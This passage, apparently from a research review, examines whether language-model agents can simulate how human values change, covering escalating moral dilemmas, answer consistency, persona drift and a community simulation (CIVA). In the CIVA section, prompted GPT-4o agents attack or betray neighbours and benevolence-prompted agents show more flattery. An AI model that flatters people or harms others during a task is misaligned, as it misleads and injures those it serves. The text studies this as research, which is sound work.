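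Comparing the same two values at both steps avoids this problem. Llama chose authority over liberty 62 per cent of the time at step 1 and 33 per cent at step 5. This reversal doesn't prove that its ordering of values changed, because the dilemmas at step 5 involve different facts and higher stakes, which could lead even an agent with fixed value weights to choose differently.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable moral principles, partly because some of the models' preferences seem to run in circles. Their main example, however, fits a consistent ranking of care, then sanctity, then fairness. DeepSeek chose care over sanctity 59 per cent of the time, sanctity over fairness 57 per cent, and care over fairness 52 per cent. They did find circles among Schwartz's values. Claude preferred self-direction to conformity, conformity to stimulation, and stimulation to self-direction.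 The last of these preferences may rest on very few dilemmas, since the rates for that pair are all round numbers such as 0.20 and 0.40. Each pair of values also appeared in different stories, so differences in the stakes could produce a circle too.

### Leaving out the earlier steps

For three of the models, Wu and colleagues also compared three formats for the dilemmas: each step shown with the earlier ones, each step alone, and all five steps at once. The table shows how often a model chose the same action in two formats.

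| Model | Earlier steps vs all five at once | Earlier steps vs each step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.6% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 90.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama | 88.9% | 59.6% |

Random choices between two options would agree about half the time, so leaving out the history changed many answers. Ordinary randomness can't explain these changes, because it would have lowered the agreement in the first column too.

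The history could affect the model's choices in two ways. It provides information about the story. Without step 3 of the wallet story, for example, the model would lack the information that the person threatening it may be lying about a sick child. The history also records the model's earlier choices, and the model may make later choices consistent with them. This record can contradict the story, because step 4 begins by stating that you refused to hand over the wallet, whatever the model chose at step 3. Researchers could separate the two influences by keeping the story and either deleting the choices or replacing them with their opposites.

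Nobody seems to have repeated the Staircase study on models released in late 2026. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) covers somewhat newer models, but it examines the values behind alternatives to a dilemma's two options. When giving advice, GPT-5 favoured justice slightly more often than people did (22.7 against 20.0 per cent of alternatives) and never favoured adaptability, which people favoured 6 per cent of the time. The paper includes a human comparison, which the Staircase study lacks, but it doesn't show how priorities change as a dilemma escalates.

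### Asking the same question again

Before treating a changed answer as a changed priority, a researcher needs to know how often a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models each question ten times, using a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and 1,613 scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often a model's ten answers were not all the same.

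| Model | Questionnaire | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27.0% |

This measure makes small lapses look serious. Someone who departs from their usual answer 10 per cent of the time will do so at least once in ten attempts on 65 per cent of questions (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Participants in the kidney study departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, so Llama and Qwen may be no less consistent than people. Mistral never changed its answers on the questionnaire, which makes it less like people in this respect.

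Mistral also became less consistent when the questions changed slightly, and its questionnaire answers then matched its usual ones only about 20 per cent of the time. Llama tended to pick whichever option came second, so when the researchers swapped the contents of the two options, it kept its original action in only 36 per cent of cases. If a simulation listed the options in a different order each day, the Llama agent's values would appear to change.

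Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in longer answers. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B three versions of each moral question, translated the answers into formal logic, and compared them in pairs. In the worst cases, the answers in 78 per cent of pairs contradicted each other. However, the versions differed in the moral tension they emphasised as well as in style, so some of the contradictions could be reasonable responses to different questions.

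### Adding a person's needs

People's priorities may also depend on what they lack at the moment. According to Biro's (2026) bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?*, earlier work shows that models can identify values but struggle to predict how psychological context affects actions. Biro tested whether describing the person's needs helps.

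The test used 616 scenarios, one for each combination of 56 values and 11 social contexts such as health or work. Each scenario offered six actions, from one that strongly served the value to one that strongly violated it. Two small models, Gemma-3n E2B and E4B, had to predict what a person would do. They answered first without a profile and then with each of 13 profiles, which rated five needs (physiological needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation) from 1 to 5.

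Most profiles barely changed the average prediction. An extreme need for esteem had the largest effect, moving the smaller model's predictions towards the value by 0.56, or about half the distance between neighbouring actions. The same profile moved the larger model's predictions by only 0.05. In the smaller model, about 70 per cent of the strongest shifts under this profile came with more erratic answers, so part of the effect may be confusion.

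The averages could also hide real effects. A person who craves esteem might care more about wealth and less about humility, and these changes would cancel out in an average over all values. Predictions for individual values did sometimes change a lot. For wealth, the prediction changed by at least one whole action in 66 of 286 combinations of context, profile and model. Biro had no data on what people with these needs do, so the study can't show whether the models responded too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

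### Changing the mix of values in a community

Zhang and colleagues studied whole communities. In CIVA, their simulation, 25 GPT-4o agents live in a small community with three factories. Each day they choose where to work, exchange messages, and may give resources away or attack each other. They remember the last three days, and any resident who runs out of resources dies. A factory's output depends on how many people work there:

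output = capacity × 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.3 × (workers − 6)</sup>)

The three capacities add up to 25 units a day, and each resident needs about one. If the residents spread out evenly, the factories produce only 25 × 0.67 = 16.7 units. The community therefore starts with a shortage, and its survival depends on how the residents respond.

Zhang and colleagues gave every resident a prompt that emphasised or rejected one of Schwartz's ten values, and ran each version three times. Rejecting benevolence quickly led to collapse. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while rejecting tradition led to a brief boom. Runs with a Mistral model showed similar patterns.

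They also estimated how many residents a thriving community could lose before it would slide towards collapse:

| Prompt for all residents | Margin before collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 |
| Reject power | 11.2 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 |

Another experiment started with 15 residents, only some of whom received the prompt. Outcomes changed abruptly at certain proportions of prompted residents, but the thresholds are uncertain. The main text puts the threshold for rejecting benevolence near 25 per cent, while the appendix describes benevolence as changing outcomes near 50 per cent. Each of the five proportions had three runs, so one unusual run could shift the apparent threshold.

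The link between values and behaviour is partly built into the prompts. Prompts in favour of power correlated with more betrayal (0.87), but they also included instructions to pursue dominance and to believe that strength decides who survives. The prompt for rejecting benevolence instructed agents to disregard other people's well-being. An agent that attacks its neighbour after such prompts is close to following instructions. It is more informative that emphasising benevolence led to more flattery (0.79), because the prompt did not mention flattery.

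Residents' assigned values don't change during a run, so CIVA compares communities with different mixes of values and doesn't simulate one whose members change their minds. The outcomes could differ, because a community in which half the residents gradually come to reject benevolence may have built up trust that a community with the same mix from the start never had. Researchers could test this by changing the prompts halfway through a run.

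### Facts, wording or character

A language model's choices can shift for at least three reasons. The model may be responding to a morally relevant fact, as even a person whose value priorities are fixed would. It may be responding to wording that should make no difference. Or it may be imitating a character by writing what a ruthless manager or a kind nurse would typically do.

Researchers can separate these by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model must decide whether a phone assistant's user should share their location, and the prompt states how much the user cares about safety and privacy.

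| Change to the prompt | Responds to relevant facts | Responds to wording | Imitates a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it or swap the options | same choice | choice may change | same choice |
| Change an irrelevant fact, such as the street name | same choice | choice may change | same choice |
| Change only the level of danger | choice may change | no systematic change | changes only if it suits the character |
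| Make the user a soldier instead of a nurse, with the same stated values and danger | same choice | choice may change | choice may change |

Each version of the scenario needs several wordings, each run several times. Suppose the model shares the location in 70 to 82 per cent of runs across five paraphrases. If it shares in about 40 per cent of runs across five paraphrases of a version with less danger, the lower danger has made a difference. But if the original paraphrases had ranged from 35 to 95 per cent, a result of 40 per cent under one new wording could be due to the wording alone.

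Recording these rates is better than recording only the most common answer. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), for example, measures a model's whole distribution of answers on a seven-point scale before and after a persuasive argument. *CORDA* (2026) asks ten models for either an urgent or a reflective decision, with and without explicit moral priorities, to test whether stating the priorities reduces the effect of this framing.

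A model's response to facts doesn't show whether its ordering of values has changed. To test for a change, researchers could show the model an escalating story and then, as with the phone assistant's user, ask about other dilemmas at several stated levels of danger. If the level at which the model changes its choice has moved in several unrelated dilemmas, the model is acting as if the weights it gives its values had changed. Repeating the test after removing the story from the prompt would show whether the change lasts.

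If a language model imitating a nurse reacts to a crisis as real nurses do, a modeller may not care how it produces the reaction. But the model may have learned a stereotype, and the modeller can't detect that by studying only simulated nurses.

### What it would take to stand in for real people

To simulate value change, language-model agents would first have to stay consistent when nothing has happened to them. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that over long conversations, models kept describing themselves in line with their assigned character but showed less of that character in what they wrote. A modeller could mistake this fading for a change in values, and a self-report questionnaire would not detect it.

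*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that repeating the full description during the conversation reduces the problem, but warns that "stability is not validity". Repetition also keeps the character's values fixed when they ought to change. The modeller then has to rewrite the description after important events, which requires a rule for how events change values. The model can rewrite its own description without a stated rule, but somebody still has to check the result against real people.

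Panel surveys make that check possible. Researchers could give a model a person's answers from the first survey and a list of what has happened to that person since, then ask it to answer the second survey as that person. The predictions would have to be more accurate than simply repeating the first answers, which is difficult because most people keep a recognisable ranking of values even over a decade. The fidelity that Wang and colleagues report concerns people's values at one time, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict how those values change.

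The simulated people should also reproduce the patterns of change found in the panels, such as opposite values moving in opposite directions.

Vaid and Whillans built a similar test for moods and attitudes at work. They had 36 models rate the engagement, creativity, trust and sense of safety of 300 simulated employees over six days, and compared the ratings with published human norms. On average, the models got the direction of known relationships, such as anxious people being less engaged, right 84.3 per cent of the time. But they failed to reproduce how one person's states rise and fall together. Larger models weren't reliably better at imitating day-to-day variation. A model could likewise reproduce the pattern that conformists tend to care less about independence, and still get wrong what happens when one person becomes more conformist.

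Language models may also exaggerate people's preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a version of the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a self-driving car should save, larger models' preferences were close to the human average, but the models applied them almost without exception. In a simulation of value change, a population of such agents might all switch sides at once, where real people would change a few at a time.

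Finally, the panel data should not appear in the model's training data. A model trained on the published results of the Dutch panel could reproduce its averages without being able to predict any individual's next answer. Using survey waves collected after the model's training ended would rule this out, but to study changes that take a decade, researchers would have to wait years or use a model trained only on older text.
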